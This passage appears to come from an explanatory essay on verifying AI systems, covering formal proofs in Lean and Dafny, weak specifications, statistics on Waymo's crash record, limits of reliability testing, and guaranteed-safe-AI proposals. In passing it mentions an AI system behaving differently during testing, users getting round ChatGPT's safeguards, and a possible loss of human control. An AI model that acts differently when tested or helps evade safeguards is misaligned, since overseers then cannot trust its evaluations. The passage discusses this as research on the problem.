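| Answers only | 99.8% | |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcripts with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The run with verifier feedback took more than a month, while each run with intermediate steps took about 75 minutes. The models trained on intermediate steps also proved answers for pairs that need more steps than the transcripts contained, so they were not just copying those steps.

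### A guarantee for each answer and an average for the model

Soundness holds for every prover and every input, so a user can rely on an accepted answer without knowing anything about the network. The user still has to trust the checker and the computer that runs it, and seL4's proofs require similar trust.

Verifiability is only an average over the inputs in μ. A model trained on numbers up to 10,000 might fail to prove anything about 12-digit numbers. Its users would get many rejections but no wrong answers. In the terms of the first section, the model and checker together are partially correct, meaning that any answer they return is right. A model that wrote only gibberish would satisfy this too, because the checker would reject everything. The average measures how often users can expect an answer.

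A rejection is also weak evidence that the answer is wrong. The model trained on plain transcripts failed to prove about 40% of its answers, but only about 1% of all its answers were wrong, so roughly 97% of the rejected answers were correct. The model trained on transcripts with intermediate steps had far fewer rejections, and about a third of those rejected answers were wrong.

### Mathematics checked in Lean

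The greatest-common-divisor checker handles only one task, but a proof assistant such as Lean can check a proof of any theorem stated in its language, so a language model can serve as the prover for a large part of mathematics. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, in which its model translated the argument for each result into Lean.

OpenAI published a much larger release on 6 October 2026, containing 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results (The Indian Express, *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*). They came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 problems. Because a group can contain alternative proofs or consequences of one result, the manuscripts don't represent 722 solved problems (Exame, *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA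 ainda não lançada*, 2026).

Many of the proofs in the release have Lean versions, but others exist only as prose, and OpenAI warned that some of these could contain errors, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. On 7 October the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), which put the share of main results with a formal version at about 42%. Lean rejects a step with the wrong sign, while a human reader can easily miss one, especially when checking hundreds of manuscripts.

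Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who told Scientific American that people should treat OpenAI's claim that single agents solved problems in one attempt as unverified until others can replicate it. A Lean proof can't verify that claim, because soundness holds for every prover. An accepted proof is equally good whether a model wrote it alone or with a lot of human help, so it isn't evidence of what the model can do.

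### Verified code

Language models can also write programs together with proofs. In Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, a programmer writes preconditions and postconditions next to the code, and an automatic solver tries to prove that the code meets them. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports that language models succeeded on 82.2% of tasks in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus (a tool for verifying Rust code), and 26.8% in Lean.

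Verus is harder partly because its proofs must handle integer overflow, which caused the bug in Bentley's binary search. *AlgoVeri* (2026) found that models working in Lean often cite lemmas that don't exist. These citations waste attempts, but they can't lead to a false proof because Lean rejects them.

Scores have risen quickly on DafnyBench, a collection of programs with their specifications but without the hints the solver needs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best result was about 68% in the original study and about 89% when researchers repeated it with newer models. *AxDafny* (2026) reports success on 725 of 782 programs, or 92.7%. Because DafnyBench supplies the specifications, a high score shows that models can find proofs, but not that they can work out what a program should do.

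### When the formal statement says something else

Lean and Dafny can't check that a formal statement says what people meant. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, illustrate this with a program that should return the largest number in a list:

{ nums is a non-empty list of whole numbers } r ← Max(nums) { r ≥ 0 }

A program that always returns 0 satisfies this triple. For the list 5, 3, 7 it returns 0, and Dafny accepts the proof. An adequate postcondition must require both that r is in the list and that no number in the list is larger than r. With only the first requirement, a program could return the first number in the list, and with only the second, it could return the largest number plus one.

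Vempaty and colleagues then examined what Dafny had proved in practice by reproducing a published method for generating code through Dafny, using Claude Opus 4.7, on a standard set of simple programming tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 samples, but 94.7% of the accepted samples had no postcondition. For these, Dafny had proved properties such as termination, but not that the output was right. The prompts contained example outputs, but in a form that Dafny assumes to be true and checks only when the program runs.

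Only 1.9% of the accepted samples had a postcondition that referred to a separately written specification. This figure overstates the problem a little because, as Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge, a postcondition can be good without referring to anything else. They criticize reporting the 99.1% on its own, not the method, which was not designed to prove such postconditions.

Their own system, VCG, requires the reference. Even so, 11.48% of its verified samples failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems, and 14.82% failed on another. If the tests and tools are right, the specifications of those programs were probably too weak or wrong. In VCG, the same language model writes the specification and the program, so the two lack the independent origins that De Millo and colleagues called for. If the model misreads the task, the same mistake can end up in both, and the proof will still succeed.

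One remedy is to test the specification with a check called Post2Exe, which turns the postcondition into a program and runs it on outputs known to be right or wrong. For example, the postcondition r ≥ 0 is too weak for a program that finds the largest of 5, 3 and 7, because it accepts 0 as an answer. The check finds only the mistakes that somebody thought to include in the test outputs.

Mathematicians have the same problem. The first question of the 1961 International Mathematical Olympiad gives three equations:

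x + y + z = a,  x² + y² + z² = b²,  xy = z²

Contestants had to solve them for x, y and z, and find the conditions on a and b under which the solutions are distinct positive numbers. The version in miniF2F, a widely used set of problems for testing AI systems, gives the conditions and requires only a proof that they hold whenever such solutions exist, so nobody has to solve the equations or show that the conditions are sufficient. Two of the conditions can each be proved in one line. The number a is positive because it is a sum of positive numbers, and squaring the first equation shows that a² is larger than b². In a discussion archived by the Lean community (2022), one participant pointed out that researchers had described their version of this problem as weaker than the original. Another said he had wrongly taken claims about solved Olympiad problems to mean the original problems.

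Such errors are common enough that Formal Conjectures, a collection of open problems stated in Lean, invites people to report and fix them. A statement can also be trivially true because its assumptions contradict each other. "Every prime number divisible by 4 is even" is a theorem, and so is the same sentence with "odd" instead of "even", because no prime is divisible by 4.

Checking a statement is still much less work than checking a long proof, and many experts will read the formal version of a famous conjecture, but the check may not be quick. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is to determine whether the equations of fluid flow can break down after a smooth start. Its agents took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to formalise and check it in Lean, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate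 de un model AI*. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the solution, called the problem "apparently" solved and said that the proof still needed review. Even if Lean has accepted every step, reviewers have to confirm that the formal definitions of a fluid, a smooth start and a breakdown match the official problem.

### Tasks with no cheap checker

Some questions have a short proof for one answer but no known short proof for the other. If a 3-SAT formula can be satisfied, the proof is a choice of true or false for each variable that satisfies it, which anyone can check. If the formula can't be satisfied, no known kind of proof is always short. Interactive proofs exist for this case and for much harder problems, as Amit and colleagues note, but the theory allows the prover unlimited computing power, so a real model may never find the replies it needs to convince the verifier.

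Other tasks lack the function F that the definition requires. A network that reports a pedestrian can outline the person, and a human can check the outline at a glance. But if the network reports an empty road, it has nothing to outline, so someone would have to search the picture, which takes too long in a moving car. A program to check the answer would itself have to recognise pedestrians. A proof about a physical action, such as a turn at a junction, would also need a mathematical model of the surroundings.

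Research mathematics written in ordinary prose has a clear standard of correctness, but applying it takes experts and time. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI published its model's attempts at ten research-level problems and noted that they were hard to verify without expert review.

Researchers have also tried training the checker. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), one network produces arguments for an answer, whether or not it is true, while another learns to judge whether the answer is correct. The pair is meant to be more reliable than the second network alone, even if the resulting method of proof isn't mathematically sound. But soundness then depends on how the trained checker behaves, and testing it against some provers doesn't rule out another that could make it accept a false answer.

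The usual theory assumes that the verifier carries out every check perfectly, which is another weakness when the verifier is a person. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies people who question a language model, and its bounds account for their mistakes. Using such bounds requires an estimate of how often people accept a bad argument, and that rate may change as models become more persuasive.

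## Driverless cars and statistical evidence of reliability

People can count a driverless car's crashes, even though the car can't attach a checkable proof to each turn it makes and nobody has a formula for safe driving that a verifier could use to check the car. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its crash counts beside estimates for human drivers. Waymo says its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat by the end of June 2026.

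| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

The counts include crashes that other people caused. The published percentages, which are rounded, imply only three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. If serious crashes follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare, independent events, a count of three gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 8.8 for the long-run average. If the human benchmark is exact, the interval for the reduction in serious crashes is therefore about 85% to 99%.

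The cars avoided the largest number of injury crashes at junctions, where they had 15 crashes with other vehicles compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark. Single-vehicle injury crashes fell by a slightly larger share, to 2 from a predicted 72. There were 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which covers automated driving systems from several companies, compares only the mix of crash types, so it doesn't need mileage data. Its results are consistent with Waymo's earlier ones, but they can't show whether crashes became rarer overall.

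### The human benchmark

Waymo uses police records and traffic volumes from the counties where its cars drive to estimate how often human drivers would have crashed on the same trips. It leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven little so far, and gives more weight to the districts where they drive most. American regulators estimate that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers by nearly half. Without that correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

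Crash rates also depend on whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both its own cars and human drivers. Comparing its crashed vehicles per mile with human crashes per mile would make its cars look nearly twice as dangerous as they are.

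The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint, set about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 against 222 billion human miles in the same areas. They took the mileage from Waymo but judged the crashes themselves. Companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, so the researchers read each report and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They kept 64 of 372 driverless Waymo crashes. That gives 1.28 per million miles against 4.06 for people, a ratio of about 0.315. The 95% interval is close to

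0.315 × e^(±1.96/√64), or 0.25 to 0.40

The 64 in this formula is the number of Waymo crashes. The human rate comes from 900,000 crashes and adds almost no uncertainty. The interval doesn't account for mistakes in reading the reports, which could matter more. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 203 crashes, so the difference would vanish only if the researchers had wrongly discarded 139 of the 308 reports they set aside. That seems unlikely. Across all companies, the police were involved in only 16% of the crashes the researchers judged too minor to report.

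Categories with fewer crashes support much weaker claims. Waymo's cars crashed with cyclists slightly more often than human drivers did, but this is based on three crashes, and the interval for the ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate runs from 0.38 to 3.69. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% above the human rate, based on two crashes.

The two human benchmarks also differ. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo adds unreported crashes and gives extra weight to dense districts, and the institute does neither. The rate for Waymo's own cars is also lower in the institute's analysis, which left out many minor crashes. Waymo's figures give a 90% reduction and the institute's give 76%. Both reductions are large, but they differ because of choices about what to compare, and no confidence interval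 accounts for that difference.

Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag deployments fell by as much as injuries did. A second objection is that average human driving includes drunk and distracted driving. Nobody knows how many miles drunk drivers cover, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober drivers. The advantage of newer vehicles is easier to adjust for, and it explains little of the difference. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92% fewer bodily-injury insurance claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent models, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

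IIHS's president, David Harkey, concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" (IIHS's announcement, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026)). Teoh and colleagues add that crashing less often than people doesn't by itself make a car safe. Waymo agrees that "safe enough" is a separate claim, and argues for it before releasing new software.

### No failures in n trials

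For rarer events, the evidence may be a record with no failures at all. Suppose a system goes through n independent trials, each with the same unknown probability p of failure. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

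After 1,000 trials without a failure, an engineer can claim with 95% confidence that the system fails at most about three times in 1,000. If it failed more often than that, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance. The same rule works for miles or hours, with a failure rate per mile or hour in place of a probability per trial.

A record with no fatal crashes can be weak evidence of safety. Teoh and colleagues found none in Waymo's 50 million miles. At the human rate in their data, 0.022 fatal crash involvements per million miles, the expected number over that distance is 1.1, and the chance of having none is e⁻¹·¹, or 33%. The 3/n upper bound on Waymo's rate is 0.06 per million miles, almost three times the human rate.

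Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this argument famous in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The American road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Showing that the cars were 20% better than human drivers would take billions of miles.

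The fleets have since outgrown that example. Waymo drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and its total is now close to 275 million. But the calculation requires a record without deaths and a constant failure rate. Waymo still considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result on deaths, so it doesn't report them separately. It has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how well the simulation predicts what cars and people would have done.

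### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers of life-critical aircraft systems have often aimed for failure rates around 10⁻⁹ per hour. Supporting that figure by the 3/n rule takes 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 34 years.

It may seem odd to give software a failure rate at all, since it doesn't wear out. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, accept that a program is simply correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. The randomness comes from its surroundings, which send it one input after another. If a program handles K inputs per hour and fails on each with probability p, the probability that it fails within t hours is

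1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Ktp)

A flight-control program might handle ten inputs a second. If its probability of failing during a ten-hour flight must be at most 10⁻⁹, its probability p of failing on each input can be at most about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. A single copy that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure.

Butler and Finelli looked for ways around this, such as measuring how quickly a program improves as people fix its bugs and extrapolating the trend. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the twenty-third bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

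Another proposal was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But no feasible experiment can confirm independence at such low failure rates, and Butler and Finelli thought the other arguments for it were too weak to justify assuming it.

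They found an exception. A system that receives one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing if engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second. Flight controls and cars receive inputs far more often, and someone also has to decide whether each answer was right.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, approached the problem through degrees of belief. Suppose an engineer begins by giving every possible failure rate λ equal weight. After t hours without a failure, each rate keeps a weight proportional to e^(−λt). Averaging the chance of surviving another s hours over these weights gives

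t/(t + s)

A system that has run for a year without failing therefore has only an even chance of getting through the next year. After a few thousand hours of testing, an engineer can be confident that a system will run for a billion hours without failing only if they were nearly that confident before the tests. They have to justify that earlier confidence with something other than the tests.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding level but concedes that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop likewise accepts that testing can establish an upper bound on the rate of dangerous failures, but not one low enough for avionics.

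Waymo can provide useful statistical evidence of reliability because the standard set by human drivers is much lower than the aviation target. At 25 miles per hour, the human benchmark of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles is about five per million hours, some 5,000 times the aviation target.

### Theorems about average error

Machine-learning theorists also prove statements about how often a network will be wrong. A generalisation bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on a network's average error on new data, based on its error on the training data, provided that all the data are drawn independently from the same source.

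For a single network chosen in advance, the chance that n random examples make its error rate look better than it is by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). Training complicates this, because it searches through many networks and may pick one that merely looks good on the examples. Suppose engineers can write the network down in L bits, using a code and a length they fixed before seeing the data. There are at most 2^L such networks, so the chance that any of them misleads by more than ε is at most 2^L · e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

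average error ≤ training error + √((L·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With 50,000 training images, a network that fits into 10,000 bits and a δ of 5%, the square root is 0.26, so a training error of 5% guarantees an average error of at most about 31%. For a network with a million weights of 32 bits each, the square root is about 15. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, that bound is true of any network, and theorists call it vacuous.

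Language models are much larger, so a useful bound requires drastic compression. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2024), Sanae Lotfi, Marc Finzi and colleagues trained a model about the size of GPT-2, an early OpenAI system, in a form with few adjustable numbers. They proved that its most likely next token is wrong at most 96.4% of the time on average, compared with more than 99.99% for random guessing. They also proved that its average penalty for poor predictions is at most 12.1 bits per token, compared with 15.6 for guessing evenly among all tokens. These bounds show that the model learned something that holds beyond its training text, but they are too weak to justify accepting a product.

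In a second paper that year, Lotfi and others counted each token as a data point instead of each document, which gave them far more data and non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters. But this narrowed the guarantee to how well the model would predict if someone redrew each next token while keeping the preceding training text unchanged, so it doesn't cover an unfamiliar conversation.

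A separate test is a better way to measure the error rate than a generalisation bound. Testing one finished network on 50,000 fresh examples removes L from the formula and shrinks the margin from 26 percentage points to about half a point. Generalisation bounds are mainly useful for helping to explain why training works.

A proof assistant could check the derivation above line by line, and it would then be as certain as anything in the seL4 proofs. But the derivation only proves a statement about averages. A network with an average error of at most 1% could still fail on every image of a child on a scooter, if such images make up less than 1% of the data. Waymo's crash counts are observations and don't prove even a statement about averages. People use a theorem of this kind to draw a conclusion from them. In both cases the conclusion holds only if the data arose as the theorem assumes.

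Randomised smoothing certifies image classifiers by adding noise. Engineers draw the noise themselves, so they know its distribution and can make every draw independent. They have no such control over the traffic a driverless car meets on the road.

### When the next mile is unlike the last

Miles aren't independent trials. Cars that run the same software share its faults, and many of them may meet the same storm or power cut on the same evening. If 1,000 cars safely cross one junction whose lights have failed, they provide much weaker evidence about failed lights in general than safe crossings at 1,000 different junctions would. When failures come in clusters, the usual formulas, which assume independence, give confidence intervals that are too narrow.

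Software updates undermine the assumption of a fixed failure rate. Waymo pools the driverless miles from all its software versions because separating them would leave too few miles for each. It points out that researchers also pool data when they evaluate automatic braking systems from several manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the service's effect on road safety so far, but a passenger wants to know how reliable the current version is.

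Under the 3/n rule, the fleet would have to drive a new release about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that its rate is below the human benchmark of 0.21 per million miles. At the pace of early 2026, that would take roughly four weeks, and there may be another release by then. To use the record of older versions, Waymo has to argue that the update made nothing worse. That argument depends on tests and on engineers' knowledge of what they changed, and that knowledge is limited when a network has been retrained.

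The roads change too. The cars have driven only on urban roads that Waymo mapped beforehand, as analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out. Its published comparison leaves out freeways, and none of its current cities gets much snow. If a share q of future driving is of a new kind, the overall crash rate will be

(1 − q) × familiar rate + q × unfamiliar rate

The existing driving record limits only the crash rate in familiar conditions. If 1% of miles were on snow and the cars crashed 100 times as often there as in familiar conditions, the overall rate would roughly double. D'Amour and colleagues found that networks with equal scores on familiar data can differ widely on unfamiliar data, so the crash rate in familiar conditions is a poor guide to the rate in unfamiliar ones.

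Results vary among the cities where Waymo operates. Its injury crash rate was 90% below the benchmark in San Francisco but 65% below it in Los Angeles, mostly because human drivers' crash rates differ so much between the two cities. A company therefore couldn't know that it would achieve the average reduction of 82% in a new city. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo hasn't yet deployed its cars, or to other companies.

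People can partly test these assumptions by comparing crash rates from month to month, looking for clusters, and keeping separate counts for each city and type of road. These checks reveal changes that have already happened, but they can't rule out a fault that appears only with the next update. They also wouldn't detect that a system behaves differently during testing.

### Trust without transparency

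Some philosophers think a good record can still justify trust in a system that nobody understands. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed this view, computational reliabilism, in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), which is about computer simulations with too many steps for anyone to follow. Their view builds on reliabilism, a theory of knowledge which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. You can know that it is raining by looking out of the window, even if you don't know how eyes work. Similarly, researchers may be justified in believing the result of an opaque simulation if the simulation is reliable.

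They still need reasons to think it reliable. Durán and Formanek name four sources of such reasons: verification and validation, checks that the results hold under small changes in the assumptions, a history of successes and failures, and expert judgement. In *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán extends the account to machine learning and to a wider range of "reliability indicators", including formal methods, performance measures and the practices of research communities. So a proof about part of a system can contribute to the case for its reliability, but it has no special status.

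This describes fairly well how Waymo argues for its cars. It also describes how examiners license human drivers without inspecting their brains. But an examiner knows from long experience how people who pass the test tend to drive in snow, and nobody has comparable experience with driverless cars.

Scorzato's *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* gives a more general reason for doubt. Scientists distinguish statistical errors, whose distribution they know, from systematic ones, such as those due to a wrong model or unbalanced data. More data reduces statistical errors, but estimating systematic errors requires additional assumptions. However much data there is, infinitely many models fit it and disagree about the next case. A familiar example is an image classifier that assigns more than 99% confidence to a wrong answer on an adversarial input.

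Scorzato grants that traditional science faces the same difficulty. Newton's laws passed every test for over two centuries before physicists found that they don't always hold. But those laws rest on a few assumptions that people can state and examine, while a deep network has too many adjustable parameters for anyone to do the same. Scorzato concludes that a plausible assessment of reliability requires a model people can interpret and can't rest on statistics alone. The exception is a network that only proposes answers for something else to check, such as one that writes proofs for Lean, because the reliability of the result then depends on the check.

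Durán doesn't rely on statistics alone either. Durán and Scorzato disagree about whether expert judgement, good practice and past success can replace an understanding of the model itself. They probably can for roads and software like those in the record, because the systematic errors that matter there have had 271 million miles to show up. Scorzato's objection is much stronger for a first winter in a snowy city. Past success is then evidence of reliability only if snow doesn't affect whatever the network relies on, and nobody can tell that from its weights.

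Reliabilism also faces an older objection, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman called the generality problem in 1998. Any event is an instance of many processes, which can differ in reliability. A left turn in tonight's rain is an instance of Waymo driving, of driving by the software released last week, and of left turns in the rain. Waymo driving has an excellent record, but this software may have made only a few hundred left turns in the rain. Even with no failures, the 3/n rule would then support only the claim that the failure rate is below about one in a hundred. Under reliabilism, we should trust the turn if the process behind it is reliable, but the theory doesn't specify which of these processes to use.

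## Advanced AI systems: guaranteed-safety proposals and safety cases

A driverless car does one job, so people can compare its crashes with those of human drivers. No single count covers everything a general-purpose AI system does, which can include writing software, answering questions and operating other programs on people's behalf. Waiting for a record of failures would also be dangerous, since the possible harms include help with a biological weapon or a loss of human control. Researchers have proposed two main standards for judging such systems in advance, a mathematical guarantee about the system's effects on the world and a safety case, which is an argument that can draw on many kinds of evidence.

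### A guarantee relative to a model of the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a guaranteed safe system by three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

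Most of the verifiers in earlier sections check claims about how a network's outputs relate to its inputs. A world model extends these claims to what happens after the network produces an output, which the ten ACAS Xu properties did not cover.

Suppose a neural network controls the pump that fills a town's water tank, where the level h must stay between 1 and 9 metres. Once an hour, the network reads the level and the price of electricity, p, and adds f(h, p) metres of water, up to a maximum of 2. Meanwhile people draw off d metres. Nobody can predict d, but the outlet pipe is too narrow for it to exceed 1. The world model is then

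next level = h + f(h, p) − d, where 0 ≤ d ≤ 1

and the safety specification is that the level is between 1 and 9 at the end of every hour. The verifier has to prove one condition on the network, for every h from 1 to 9 and every possible price:

2 − h ≤ f(h, p) ≤ 9 − h

The left half ensures that the level stays at 1 or above even if people draw the full metre. The right half ensures that it stays at 9 or below even if they draw nothing. So if the level is in range now, it will be in range an hour later, and by the same reasoning after any number of hours. The range is an invariant, like those in the seL4 proof. The resulting theorem is:

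if the level starts between 1 and 9 metres, changes each hour by exactly what the network adds minus what people draw, and people never draw more than 1 metre an hour, then it is between 1 and 9 metres at the end of every hour

The theorem holds however the network responds to prices. It doesn't require anyone to understand why the network fills the tank at night or to predict what people will do. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach for human behaviour that can't be predicted. The model allows a set of behaviours without assigning them probabilities, and the proof has to cover all of them.

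By Turner's criterion, the safety condition is a specification, because engineers repair the network if it lets the tank run dry. The world model is instead a theory of the tank, because they repair the equation if the level falls by 1.2 metres in an hour with the pump off.

A burst pipe would make that theory false. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for such errors. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least

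(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an ε of one in 100,000 per hour, the tank is guaranteed at least a 91.6% chance of staying safe for a year, but only 41.6% for ten years. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore also propose watching for signs that the model has failed and handing control to a simpler backup. Engineers can also verify the system for a limited period and require a new check before it continues.

### Degrees of guarantee

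The tank is an easy case because engineers can write down both its physics and its limits. For harder cases, Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide.

| Component | Weak version | Intermediate version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
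| Safety specification | A rule in ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI system | Hand-written conditions for a few limited properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | A standard set of tests | An automated search that would cover every input if it ran forever | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), want proofs to cover hardware too, so that sensors and chips come with evidence that they meet their specifications. They would also replace some networks with conventional code. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small example in which software analyzed a network trained to add numbers and produced a Python program that does the same thing. His group then proved in the verification language Dafny that the program adds any numbers correctly. This avoids the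 difficulties of verifying a network, because the finished product is ordinary code and the proof is about that code.

The argument for this effort is that testing can't rule out a failure nobody has thought of. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better theory of structures later brought the collapse rate below 0.4% per decade.

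Guaranteed-safety proposals place the burden of proof on developers once a system exceeds some threshold of risk or capability. Tegmark would write this into law and ban artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, much as American law bans selling drugs without them. A developer's guarantee would fail if something happened that its model of the world excludes, if its specification permitted a harm, or if its verifier made a mistake.

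### Physics, people and harm

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson doubts that the approach can work for the dangers that matter most. Dickson starts from the fact that proofs apply to systems of symbols. For example, engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the check covered only bugs in the code. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%.

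Complexity is a further obstacle. Dickson argues that determining whether an arbitrary DNA sequence could harm people would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation would also need the body's starting state. Google's map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes and still needed correction by hand. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds estimates that proofs about DNA would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

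A commenter on Dickson's post objected that the proposal is narrower, because Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. For a machine that compares each order with a fixed list, such a proof could be made without any biology. But the paper also proposes an AI system that verifies whether a sequence's risk of harmful applications stays below a set limit, which does require biology, so the commenter and Dickson are each right about part of the proposal. The narrow property is feasible to prove, but it wouldn't stop somebody from ordering a new virus that isn't on the list.

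Harm is also hard to specify outside biology. A specification that forbids a chatbot from giving harmful advice has to account for who follows the advice and what happens next. In Dickson's example, the reader of a reply might post it online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger. Someone modelling the reply's effects wouldn't know whose mind to include. Even a genuine photograph can mislead people when somebody shows it out of context.

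Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge these problems. One could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but nobody can yet read beliefs reliably from a network's weights. One could also measure something simpler that usually accompanies harm, but a system that optimises against that measure may score well while still giving harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow specifications that contain trained networks, like the sign recogniser in the section on image classifiers. People would have to validate those networks separately.

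### The defenders' replies

Dickson thought the proposal's supporters were promising failure rates of zero. Martinez Suñe answered that the specification can refer to probabilities of harm, so a guarantee might be that a certain accident happens less than once in a million hours. This corrects Dickson's description, but proving that a rate is small requires a model of the world just as much as proving that it is zero.

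Dalrymple and colleagues give two replies to the charge that the world is too complex to model. The first is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and theirs requires people to write them down, where outsiders can challenge them. This is an advantage because a regulator can dispute an assumption more easily when it is stated, as in the claim that people never draw more than a metre of water an hour.

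Their second reply is that an AI system could seriously endanger humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if this is possible, accurate world models are possible too. However, a safety proof has to cover every route an attacker could take, while the attacker needs to understand only one that works. The AI system's knowledge may also be in a form that neither people nor verifiers can use.

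Treating human behaviour as a set of possibilities doesn't solve the problem either. In the tank, the outlet pipe keeps that set small. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by one of the proposal's authors, asked how anyone could do the same for human psychology. People can react to a message in an enormous number of ways. If the model includes them all, almost any message has some reaction that leads to harm, and the verifier has to reject nearly everything the chatbot could write. If the model leaves some out, people may react in a way the proof doesn't cover. The method is therefore most promising where something other than psychology, such as a pipe, a password or a power line, limits what people can do.

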